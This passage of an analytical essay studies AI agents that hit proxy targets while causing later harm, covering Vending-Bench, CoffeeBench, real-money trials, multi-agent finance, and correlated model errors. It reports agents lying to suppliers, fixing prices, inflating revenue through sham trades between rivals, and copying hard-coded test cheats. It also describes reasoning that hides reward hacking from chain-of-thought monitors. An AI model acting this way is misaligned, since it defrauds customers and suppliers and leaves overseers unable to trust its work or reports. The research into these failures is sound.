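Andon Labs tested Opus 4.8 in May and found none of the deception it had seen in earlier Claude models, though Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, less often than they had. It also earned much less than they did. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) attributes this mostly to bad management. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It accepted supplier prices about twice as high, often left the machine nearly empty, and rewrote the same strategy document around 100 times per run. An agent can avoid all of these mistakes without lying to anyone. The training that made Opus 4.8 less deceptive may also have made it more trusting, but the results don't establish that.

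Opus 5.5 is another model that behaved better than its predecessor, at least toward rivals, and earned less. It considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time. Its refusal to collude can't explain why its balance was about $1,900 lower than Opus 5's in the version without rivals, where there is nobody to collude with.

Differences in profit between models reflect both honesty and business skill, and skill probably matters more. According to the research group Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year. Even GPT-6 Astra made only a quarter of that. To measure how much profit comes from deception, researchers would have to run the same model with and without deception.

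Reinforcement learning makes much the same comparison between one model's attempts at the same task. Training agents on their final balance would therefore tend to reinforce the lie that gets soda for $1.00, even though another company's honest model earns more.

### Whether the instructions or the simulation are to blame

The agents' goal invites deception but doesn't require it, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 had the same goal and didn't lie. BusinessDay reports that Andon Labs instructed Opus 4.6 to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance, and the prompt that Andon Labs now publishes tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". The agents that lied could therefore be seen as doing what they were told, just as a person who got those instructions for a board game would bluff without feeling dishonest.

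The agents may also know that nobody is getting hurt. Andon Labs accepts this, and writes that a model can rationalize its actions if it doesn't think they affect real people. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

Andon Labs doesn't think this explains everything. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", and later proposed it under the name of market stabilization. It also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. If it had regarded the exercise as a game, it would have had little reason to refuse. Based on a few runs, Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much harm it would do. If that is right, the misconduct that remains in such a model will be the kind that takes longest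 to detect.

When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it usually seemed to be worried about a penalty that the simulation might contain. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had given ethical reasons for declining. An agent that fears penalties might behave better in a real market, where penalties exist, so Vending-Bench could exaggerate the problem. But it might behave worse in any part of a real business that nobody checks.

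### Revenue from coffee that nobody drinks

A newer simulation includes some of the later consequences of deception. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six agents run two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers, which trade with one another for 90 simulated days. The researchers, from the Japanese AI company Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, put each of eight models in charge of one roaster and told it to maximize net income. None of the eight traded with the rival roaster or sent it a message, so a profit goal alone didn't lead to misconduct here. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, $15,925, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $14,369.

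Sugiura and colleagues then gave both roasters a target of $20,000 in revenue within 30 days, more than any model had reached in that time without a target. They wrote in the prompt that an agent that missed the target would be replaced and that profit was irrelevant to its evaluation.

On the first day, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two roasters sell each other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 33 times the most that consumers would pay. Each would record $30,000 in revenue. Neither would need cash, because payment wasn't due for 90 days and the test ended after 30. The model had never lied in Vending-Bench, and it didn't lie here either, explaining the plan openly to its rival. The trade would mislead only someone who later relied on the revenue figure.

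With a net-income target of $8,000 instead, the agents found a version that raised profit. In one run, each roaster sold the other 1 kg of raw coffee, which had cost about $7, for $12,000. Each recorded a profit of

12,000 − 7 = $11,993

and kept the kilogram it had bought on its books at $12,000. The profit is reversed as soon as a roaster sells that kilogram at its market price of about $7. In this case, the later loss is a matter of bookkeeping and needs no guess about customers or courts. The trade also hurt real business during the test. One roaster turned away orders from both retailers because filling them would have used up the $12,000 kilogram first.

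Accountants deal with this by revaluing stock at the end of the period, which moves the later loss into the period the target covers. The table shows how many of the three runs had GPT-6 Astra and a rival carry out an inflated trade.

| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Net-income target, no revaluation | Net-income target, with revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
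| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works only if a partner agrees to it, and Sonnet 5.5 turned down every proposal in nine runs. That result is still compatible with it agreeing in up to 28% of runs, so an owner shouldn't count on it always refusing.

Revaluation made these trades rare but didn't end the gaming. Near the end of the test, two GPT-6 Astra agents stopped selling their best coffee to retailers and sold it to each other instead, at the highest price the revaluation allowed.

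Adding one sentence to the prompt, either a warning about an audit or a ban on fraud, worked better and stopped the inflated trades. This suggests that critics of Vending-Bench's prompt are right that wording matters a great deal. The agents then pursued their targets by legitimate means, such as selling coffee below cost, but this would still leave an owner worse off if they had set a revenue target to make money.

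### Agents with real money

Trials in real businesses could show whether deception eventually hurts the business, but so far the trials have been short or the agents haven't made money. In December 2025, Anthropic and journalists at the Wall Street Journal gave an agent $1,000 to run a vending kiosk. It bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and lost its money through poor purchases, not deception. Andon Labs expanded from a vending machine in Anthropic's office to AI-run stores and cafes within a year, as Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). One of its agents, Mona, has made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and lost money on a publicity event, according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence. Neither fact shows how Mona treats customers or suppliers.

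Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which crude deception failed at once. Seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it switched to billing strangers for work it hadn't done. The agents' invoices came to $12,431, and Bottleneck Labs voided all of them. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent so much spam that one recipient complained publicly. The agents had no revenue and lost nearly $3,200, most of it in fees for running the models. Strangers notice a false invoice right away, but a supplier who hears an invented quote may never learn that it was false.

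Andon Labs forbade such tactics in its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test with real money that began on November 30, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The models had to offer easy refunds and couldn't contact strangers to find customers, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. All 15 businesses lost money.

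GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203. A new business has to pay for advertising before it can expect customers, so a ranking by profit after 77 hours favors the agent that spends the least.

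## Strategies that fail when many agents use them

A shortcut through a side street saves time only while few other drivers take it, and a business strategy can work the same way. Suppose a strategy earns its user $100 a day, minus $1 for every other company that adopts it. While only one company uses it, that company makes $100 a day, whether the trial lasts a week or a year. Once 150 companies use it, each of them loses $49 a day.

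Other agents using the same strategy can change its result by copying a bad habit, reacting to one another's moves, or all rushing to sell the same things at once.

### Agents that copy a cheat

Coding agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's code. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether they pick up cheating from one another. The study's 17 experiments, each with a design and predictions fixed in advance, cover six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. About 80% of these agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

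Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. For example, a test might expect 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program fails that test, so an honest agent has to accept the failure or stop and report the mistake. A cheating agent adds a special case that returns 5, which the instructions explicitly banned.

7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 and 16 that shared a file of their teammates' earlier code, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

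Testing agents one at a time would badly underestimate cheating in such a team. If each of 16 agents has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round, there is a 69% chance that at least one will. If 94% of the team then follows, about two-thirds of the second round's submissions will be cheats on average.

The gap between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of copying, though. The cheats in those teams came from live teammates, so agents with a problem that invites cheating were more likely to see a cheat and also more likely to cheat anyway. Vaid got a cleaner comparison by planting the cheats:

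| Share of agents that cheated | No cheat in the file | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, mostly because of one added sentence stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and did not see the sentence.

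Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, though its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 3.5%.

Catching cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file cheated too. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat works as a kind of permission, and that any cheat, even a rejected one, shows the agent how to pass a test that no correct program can pass.

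Honest teammates had more influence when they spoke up early. One warning in the team chat limited cheating to 20% when the cheat had no label, but 82% of agents still cheated if the system had accepted the cheat before the warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

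Imitation can't explain all of that. The planted cheater had only six neighbors, about 3% of the 191 agents that were free to choose, so most of the first 11% had never seen its code. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty file, which suggests that seeing teammates fail led to some of the early cheating. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

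In most of these experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and an agent had no honest way to pass. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case in which an agent found the first cheat itself. Agents were trying to prove mathematical conjectures in Lean, a proof-checking language, and one found that it could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques, and the swarm soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

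Copying is harder to measure in incidents like this than in an experiment. Some OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board in 2026, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that found it may therefore have needed little persuading to use the exploits.

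### Prices that rise without an agreement

The agents in Vending-Bench formed cartels by messaging one another. Pricing software can keep prices high without communicating if it reacts quickly to a rival's price.

Suppose two gas stations on the same road each sell 5,000 liters a day. If they compete hard, each makes 8 cents a liter, or €400 a day. If both charge 3 cents more, each makes €550. If one then goes back to the lower price and the other doesn't, the first might sell 8,000 liters and make €640. It gains €90 a day until its rival cuts its price too, and then makes €150 a day less than before the first cut.

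A station that cuts its price gains €630 if its rival takes a week to match the cut, and it comes out ahead as long as both return to the higher price within about four days after that. If the rival's software matches the cut in five minutes, the station gains 31 cents and loses them over the next three minutes. Neither station then has a reason to cut its price, even if the two never communicate.

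Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the general condition. Let C be a seller's profit per period at the high price, N its profit under competition, and D its profit when it undercuts a rival that stays high. Let ρ be the chance that the rival detects the cut and then competes forever after. The high price can last if each seller values next period's profit, relative to this period's, by at least

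(D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)).

With the gas stations' figures, the threshold is 90 / (90 + 150ρ). If the rival always notices a cut, it is 0.375, which nearly any business meets when a period is a day. If the rival notices one cut in ten, the threshold rises to 0.86.

Since 2013, every gas station in Germany has had to report price changes to a government office in real time, so that drivers can compare prices on their phones. Rival stations can see those prices too. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, using the prices of every station in the country from 2016 to 2018.

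They couldn't observe which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed suddenly within four weeks, which was true of about 30% of stations. A station might also adopt because its local market is changing, so they based their estimates on how many other stations of the same brand had adopted.

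| Area | Change in profit margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +3.2 cents a liter, or about 38% |

A trial at one station would therefore have found no effect on margins. Even a trial at both stations could easily have missed the effect, since margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted the software. By then, stations had become more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to match an increase. Assad and colleagues take this as evidence that the software learned that undercutting rivals is unprofitable.

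The finding that margins rise only if all the stations in an area adopt algorithmic pricing is more certain than the 38% figure. An earlier draft by Assad and her coauthors put the increase at 28%. The version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) confirms the finding and extends it to areas with three stations.

This strategy worked for the stations, but drivers paid about 4 cents more per liter, or €2 more for a 50-liter tank. A driver who compared the two stations would have seen nothing wrong, because both had high prices.

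Language models can reach the same outcome. Keppo and colleagues tested agents that ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and set prices for up to 1,000 rounds. The agents saw their own sales and profits and usually their rivals' past prices, but not the formula for demand. With two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.92.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
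|---|---|---|
| Two told to care only about the current round | $1.47 | 0% |
| Two told to value future profits | $1.80 | 22% |
| One of each | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient sellers, one without data on its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| A language model and an older learning algorithm | $1.51 to $1.58 | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient language models | $2.00 | 36% |
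| Five patient language models | $1.51 | 3% |

The first company to replace its old pricing algorithm with a language model would get results similar to those in the fifth row, and a regulator who studied that company would find prices close to the competitive level. Once its rival switched too, prices could rise to the level in the second row. A difference in size between the two models wouldn't prevent the increase, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one.

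Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile, since real companies differ in their goals, data and software. That is reasonable for most rows of the table, but the result for five sellers looks less reassuring. The percentages all use the competitive price for two sellers as the baseline, and competition among five should push prices lower. With the study's demand formula and default settings, the competitive price for five sellers is about $1.31. The five agents never settled on a stable price, but they ended about 15% above that price.

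Companies may also make their agents more alike without meaning to. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) gave two pricing agents the same strategic instructions and had another language model revise them after each set of simulated markets. Three revisions didn't significantly raise total profit, but prices became steadier and the agents split the profit more evenly, with earnings close to a monopolist's. The instructions also worked in markets the agents hadn't seen. Two rivals that buy their pricing agent from the same vendor could end up sharing instructions in the same way. The study's statistical evidence is modest (p = 0.03 for the last round).

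In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), the agents chose how much to produce, and their total output determined the price. They held back production, and the price sometimes reached twice the competitive level (the abstract has "200% above", which would be three times). When the largest few firms instead had to choose the most profitable quantity given their rivals' previous moves, prices fell back to competitive levels. A regulator might therefore need to control only a few companies, if it could work out the most profitable response in a real market.

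### When every fund sells at once

High prices hurt customers. In a crowded trade, the users of the strategy hurt one another.

Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money, borrows $700 million and buys $800 million of shares. Its lender allows it to hold shares worth at most eight times its own capital. If the shares fall by 2%, the fund loses $16 million. With $84 million of capital left, it can hold only $672 million of shares. It now owns $784 million, so it has to sell $112 million. One fund can probably do that without moving the market much. If 20 such funds own the same shares, together they have to sell more than $2 billion. Prices fall further, and the lender's rule forces another round of sales.

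Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that bet on small price gaps between similar bonds, had about $4.8 billion of capital at the start of 1998, according to *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management*. On August 17, Russia defaulted on some of its government bonds. Frightened investors moved to the safest bonds, and the gaps widened. Lenders demanded more collateral, forcing funds to sell, which widened the gaps further. Long-Term Capital Management lost $550 million on August 21 and more than 90% of its capital over the year.

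*Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by congressional auditors, explains that the US Federal Reserve worried not only about the fund's losses but also about a rapid sale of its positions together with the related positions of other investors. At a U.S. House hearing, committee chairman James Leach said that it had taken the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and a group of 14 banks to keep the fund solvent. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, emphasized excessive borrowing. The two explanations are compatible, since debt forces a fund to sell before prices recover.

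The effect of crowding is easier to isolate in August 2007, when several of the most consistently profitable hedge funds lost 5% to 30% in under two weeks. These were quantitative funds, which use statistical models to pick hundreds of stocks to buy and hundreds to bet against. Their bets were supposed to cancel out movements in the overall market, which was calm when the losses began.

Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' trades, so *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) simulates a simple strategy of the same type. Each day the strategy buys stocks that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better, sizing each position in proportion to the stock's distance from the average. It profits when prices bounce back. Before trading costs, it made an average of 1.38% a day in 1995. But as more money went into such strategies, the profits shrank,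 and funds had to borrow more to keep their returns up.

| Year | Average daily return without extra borrowing | Positions per $1 of capital needed to match 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.57% | $2.00 |
| 2000 | 0.44% | $2.56 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | $3.04 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | $7.76 |
| 2007 | 0.13% | $8.96 |

An investor who looked only at a fund's returns would have seen little change over those years, even though the fund's positions per dollar invested more than quadrupled.

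With $8 of positions per $1 of capital, the simulated strategy lost 4.6% on Tuesday (August 7), 11.3% on Wednesday and 11.4% on Thursday, then gained 23.7% on Friday. A fund that kept its positions all week would have lost less than 2%, while one that halved them on Thursday night, out of caution or because a lender insisted, would have lost about 14%.

Khandani and Lo think that one or more large funds suddenly sold their stock portfolios, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. These sales moved the prices of stocks that similar funds held, and those funds cut their positions too. Friday's rebound fits this explanation, because prices would have stayed down if the companies had become less valuable. The evidence is indirect, and they call their hypotheses tentative. In a follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), they used data on individual transactions to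 trace the main sale to the morning of Monday, August 6. They also found that traders who normally buy when others are selling temporarily withdrew, starting on August 8.

Testing the strategy against an earlier crisis wouldn't have helped, because the danger came from how popular the strategy had become since then. Khandani and Lo ran the simulation on August and September 1998, when Long-Term Capital Management was failing, and found no sign of trouble. Fewer funds used such strategies in 1998, with less money and probably less debt. By contrast, a test on past crashes would have shown losses from selling crash insurance.

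### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

The quantitative funds didn't need to copy one another to end up with similar portfolios, because they looked for patterns in the same historical data with similar methods, and many used the same commercial risk software. Companies that build on AI models are in a similar position. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply 80% of the market for the underlying models, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how to insure AI agents.

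Using models from different companies reduces shared mistakes less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Coming from the same company raised the rate of agreement by only about 2 percentage points.

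A third may be too low a baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If each model independently picks the most tempting one 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time, two models will agree on

0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5%

of their shared mistakes without having anything else in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a similar point about the difficulty of questions. If all models do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, they will agree more often than their average accuracy implies. How much agreement counts as excessive depends on what one would expect from independent models.

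The same caution applies to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. The correlation between their errors was 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Even good forecasters who never consulted each other would also have correlated errors, because an unexpected event makes all of them wrong in the same direction.

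For someone who relies on several models, it matters less why they agree than what happens when they're wrong. Suppose a company averages the decisions of N models, each with an error of variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The variance of the average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / N.

Adding models shrinks the second term but not the first. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) estimated both terms by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios. (Andrew Lo, who also studied the quantitative funds, is a coauthor.) The variance was 0.021 for a single model, and adding models couldn't bring it below 0.010. Averaging ten models would cut the variance by about 47%, compared with 90% if they were independent. More capable models were more correlated with each other, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. However,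 the study measured the part of each trade that wasn't explained by the gap between price and true value, and some of that may be a sensible reaction to other information, such as a recent trend.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one stock, replacing more and more random traders with copies of a single language model. With accurate information, the price stayed closer to the stock's true value as the share of AI traders rose. The researchers then used commentary to falsely tell every agent that its estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high. The price instead moved further from the true value as the share of AI traders rose. With only AI traders, the average error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

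A company that tested such an agent in ordinary conditions would have good reason to adopt it, and so would its competitors. The simulation is a harsh test because the commentary also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, and real traders don't all read the same eight comments. The simulation used one model at a time, so it can't show whether a mixture of models would have been as easy to mislead.

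In hiring, shared judgments would harm applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms hiring for the same kind of job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm ranked the résumés with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Many of those people may have been unsuited to the job, and good human recruiters would also reject some applicants everywhere. But if the models make the same mistake about someone's résumé, applying to more firms won't help, and no single firm's records will show the shared mistake.

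None of these studies examined a real event in which many companies' AI systems made the same costly mistake at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also gives two reasons to expect that a fault at one provider would do limited damage. Each provider offers several families of models that fail in different ways, and most developers keep a backup from another provider.

A backup model is most useful in an outage, when the failure is obvious. It is much less useful against a mistake that both models make, because nobody knows to switch. Using the second model as a checker has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

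## What the cases share and where the comparison with finance breaks down

The table compares the seven cases. The option fund LJM represents finance, and Vaid's teams of coding agents represent groups.

| Case | Proxy | Early evidence | What brought the failure out | Delay | Who gained and who lost | Late harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LJM | Investment returns | Worst day a loss of about 9% | A 6% market fall | About 5 years | Managers gained, investors lost | Observed |
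| Reward-model experiments | Reward model's score | Score and quality both rose | More optimization | None in calendar time | No users, so nobody | Observed, with a model as judge |
| GPT-4o update | User approval | Good tests and ratings | Release to all users | 3 days | Flattered users lost | Flattery observed, lasting harm disputed |
| Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 | Probably use of the search tool | No test looked for it | Study of real conversations | Probably weeks | Users who trusted unchecked answers lost | Behavior observed, harm inferred |
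| Coding agents | Tests passed | Working features | Later changes to the same program | Several features, perhaps years | Developers gained speed, later maintainers lost | Decay observed, cost to companies inferred |
| Vending-Bench | Bank balance after a year | Lies lowered costs | Nothing, because the simulation ends first | Unknown | Owners would gain, customers and suppliers would lose | Inferred |
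| Teams of coding agents | Visible tests passed | 7% cheated when alone | A teammate's accepted cheat | One round | Anyone relying on the code would lose | Cheating observed, harm inferred |

Of these cases, only LJM's record shows years of gains followed by a loss that outweighed them. In the AI cases, either the failure appeared quickly or the late harm is still inferred rather than observed. Such failures may be rare in AI, or it may be too early to tell. Most projects in the Cursor study adopted the tool after August 2024, so they have had it for less than half as long as LJM's mutual fund operated before collapsing.

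In every case that caused a loss, people who hadn't chosen the strategy bore most of it. Even LJM's investors, who chose the fund, had no say in how many puts it sold.

### Where option selling is a good model

Selling puts closely resembles an AI failure with a rare trigger. The fund collects premiums and the agent passes its tasks until the trigger occurs. A long clean record is evidence that the failure is rare, but it doesn't show how large the loss will be. LJM's risk officer allegedly estimated the worst possible day by doubling the worst day so far, but nobody could have worked out the right multiple from the fund's past returns.

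The comparison with finance also holds where a good record could come from either skill or hidden risk. In Vending-Bench, GPT-6 Astra, which was honest, finished only about 8% ahead of GPT-6 Sol, which cheated its suppliers. In a real business, GPT-6 Sol's owner could face lawsuits, but the two balances don't show that risk. Andon Labs could tell which agent had cheated because it had read what the agents wrote.

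### Where the comparison breaks down

Harm that builds up gradually leaves evidence along the way. In the coding benchmark by Orlanski and colleagues, the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled, even though the share of a program's lines that agents changed fell from 97% early in a problem to 30% late in it. A company that tracked the cost of similar changes could notice such a trend and pay someone to clean up the program before it became unmanageable. Test results might not give enough warning, since the pass rate on the benchmark's more detailed tests fell only from 62.7% to 57.7%. With puts, the daily returns may show no such trend.

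Many losses from AI also have no market price. Traders quote prices for puts every day, so an outsider can work out what it would cost to close LJM's positions without having to trust LJM. Nobody quotes a price for the chance that a chatbot will encourage someone's delusion. Suppose an update saves each of a million people a minute a day and leads one of them to give up a medical treatment. Whether the update is worthwhile depends on how one weighs the time saved against that person's health, and past performance can't determine that.

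A company can often withdraw a model much faster than a fund can close its positions. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the old GPT-4o. LJM had to sell during a market panic, when its positions were most expensive to close. But withdrawing a model doesn't undo what users have already done on its advice, and it helps less when the model's output stays in use. A company that stops using a coding agent still has the code the agent wrote. OpenAI retired the personality that had encouraged talk of goblins, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training on earlier models' responses.

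The biggest difference may be that in most of the AI cases nobody chose the risk. Foster and Young's unskilled fund manager picks a failure rate low enough that the fund will probably survive for as long as investors are likely to watch. A test can also favor agents that fail rarely, without anyone intending it. Suppose training produces equal numbers of agents that fail once in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tasks. A test that requires 200 tasks without a failure passes almost none of the agents that fail once in 10 tasks, 13% of those that fail once in 100, 82% of those that fail once in 1,000 and 98% of those that fail once in 10,000. About 93% of the agents that pass therefore fail no more than once in 1,000 tasks.

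The risks that remain after testing are much like those a dishonest fund manager would choose. But the manager can make smaller bets when investors demand more frequent reports, whereas a finished model's failure rate doesn't change with the length of the test. Longer tests therefore help with AI, provided nobody keeps training the model to pass them.

Vending-Bench is a partial exception, because some of its agents considered the risk. Claude Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests carried no clear penalty. The agent would have made that decision itself, and an owner who had only told it to make money might not have known about it.

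### Reading an agent's reasoning

*Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* concluded that pay rules won't stop fund managers from gaming their fees unless investors can see what the funds are doing. An agent's owner seems better placed than those investors, because the owner can usually read a log of what the agent did and often its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem.

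An agent's log of actions is the closer equivalent of a fund's positions, because someone can check it against the facts. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments caught nearly every cheat by reading the submitted code, and Andon Labs could check a quoted price against the real one. In both cases, the checker knew what to look for. But OpenAI's testers read GPT-4o's flattering answers before the launch, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

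A chain of thought is more like a fund manager's private email. The LJM owner's remark that he would run if he were an investor revealed more than the fund's newsletters did, but investors couldn't count on him to write it down. A model's reasoning also doesn't commit it to anything, whereas a position in 2,300 puts commits a fund to a loss that anyone can calculate for a given fall in the market.

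Models can also leave out what influenced them when they explain their actions, as Vaid notes, citing Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025). Agents that copied an accepted cheat often wrote that the team's record showed the approach was acceptable. Vaid trusted these explanations less than experiments that changed only the label on the cheat. Adding one line about an audit reversing the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the acceptance did matter, as the agents had written. But it can't have been their only reason, because 68% still copied the cheat after the reversal.

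Researchers can look for the same influence inside a model. Vaid trained a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect when Llama 3.1 had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant having explicit permission, agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap. The probe also needs access to the model's internals, which most companies that rent a model don't have.

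Using the chain of thought in training can make it less reliable. Baker and colleagues (2025), in work that Vaid summarizes, found that a monitor could detect reward hacking by reading coding agents' reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and optimized strongly, the agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that concealment also develops when training penalizes only the final actions, so leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not prevent it.

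A faulty reward can do similar damage even if nobody is trying to train against a monitor, according to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). The flaw a company needs to find may therefore also make the model's reasoning less useful for finding it. The paper proposes a partial remedy and lists other threats to monitoring, such as accidentally letting graders see the chain of thought, or models that reason without words. It repeats Korbak and colleagues' argument that readable reasoning is a matter of "good fortune rather than inevitability".

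*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain of five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. The first is that a model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex problems. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time. The paper recommends that developers publish an indicator for each condition so that outsiders can see where monitoring first fails.

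Some of OpenAI's forecasts depend on being able to read a model's reasoning. OpenAI counted how often GPT-5.4 stated things that its own reasoning had marked as untrue. If a later model stopped marking untrue statements in its reasoning, the count would fall to zero whether or not the model had become more honest. OpenAI acknowledges that it may miss some misbehavior if future models' reasoning becomes harder to read or if they learn to hide their intent.

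Chains of thought are still useful after an incident. The Cooperative AI Foundation reproduces the reasoning of an OpenAI agent that was using exploits suggested by other agents. But one company's logs, even if complete and accurate, can't show what its competitors' agents are doing. Similarly, a quantitative fund in 2007 knew its own positions but couldn't see how many other funds held the same ones.

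### When a late loss deters an early adopter

If nobody can reliably see the risk in advance, the prospect of paying for the harm might still make a company careful. Suppose a company can deploy an agent that earns g in each period and causes a loss of L to other people after T periods. The company has a chance q of being made to pay. It can't pay more than its wealth, W, so it pays the smaller of L and W. A discount factor d, slightly below 1, expresses how much less the company values money one period later. Deploying the agent pays if

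g(1 − d^T) / (1 − d) > d^T × q × min(L, W).

The left side is the present value of T periods of gains, and the right side is the present value of the expected payment. For example, with one-month periods, g = 1, T = 24, d = 0.98, q = 0.5, L = 1,000 and W = 50, the company gains 19.2 and expects to pay 15.4, so it deploys the agent. The harm to others has a present value of 616, about 32 times the company's gain.

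| Change to the example | Gain | Expected payment | Does deploying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2 | 15.4 | Yes |
| Wealth of at least 1,000 | 19.2 | 308 | No |
| 70% chance of having to pay | 19.2 | 21.6 | No |
| Loss after 12 months | 10.8 | 19.6 | No |
| Loss after 10 years, wealth of at least 1,000 | 45.6 | 44.3 | Yes |
| Company keeps its 24 months of gains, so wealth is 74 | 19.2 | 22.8 | No |

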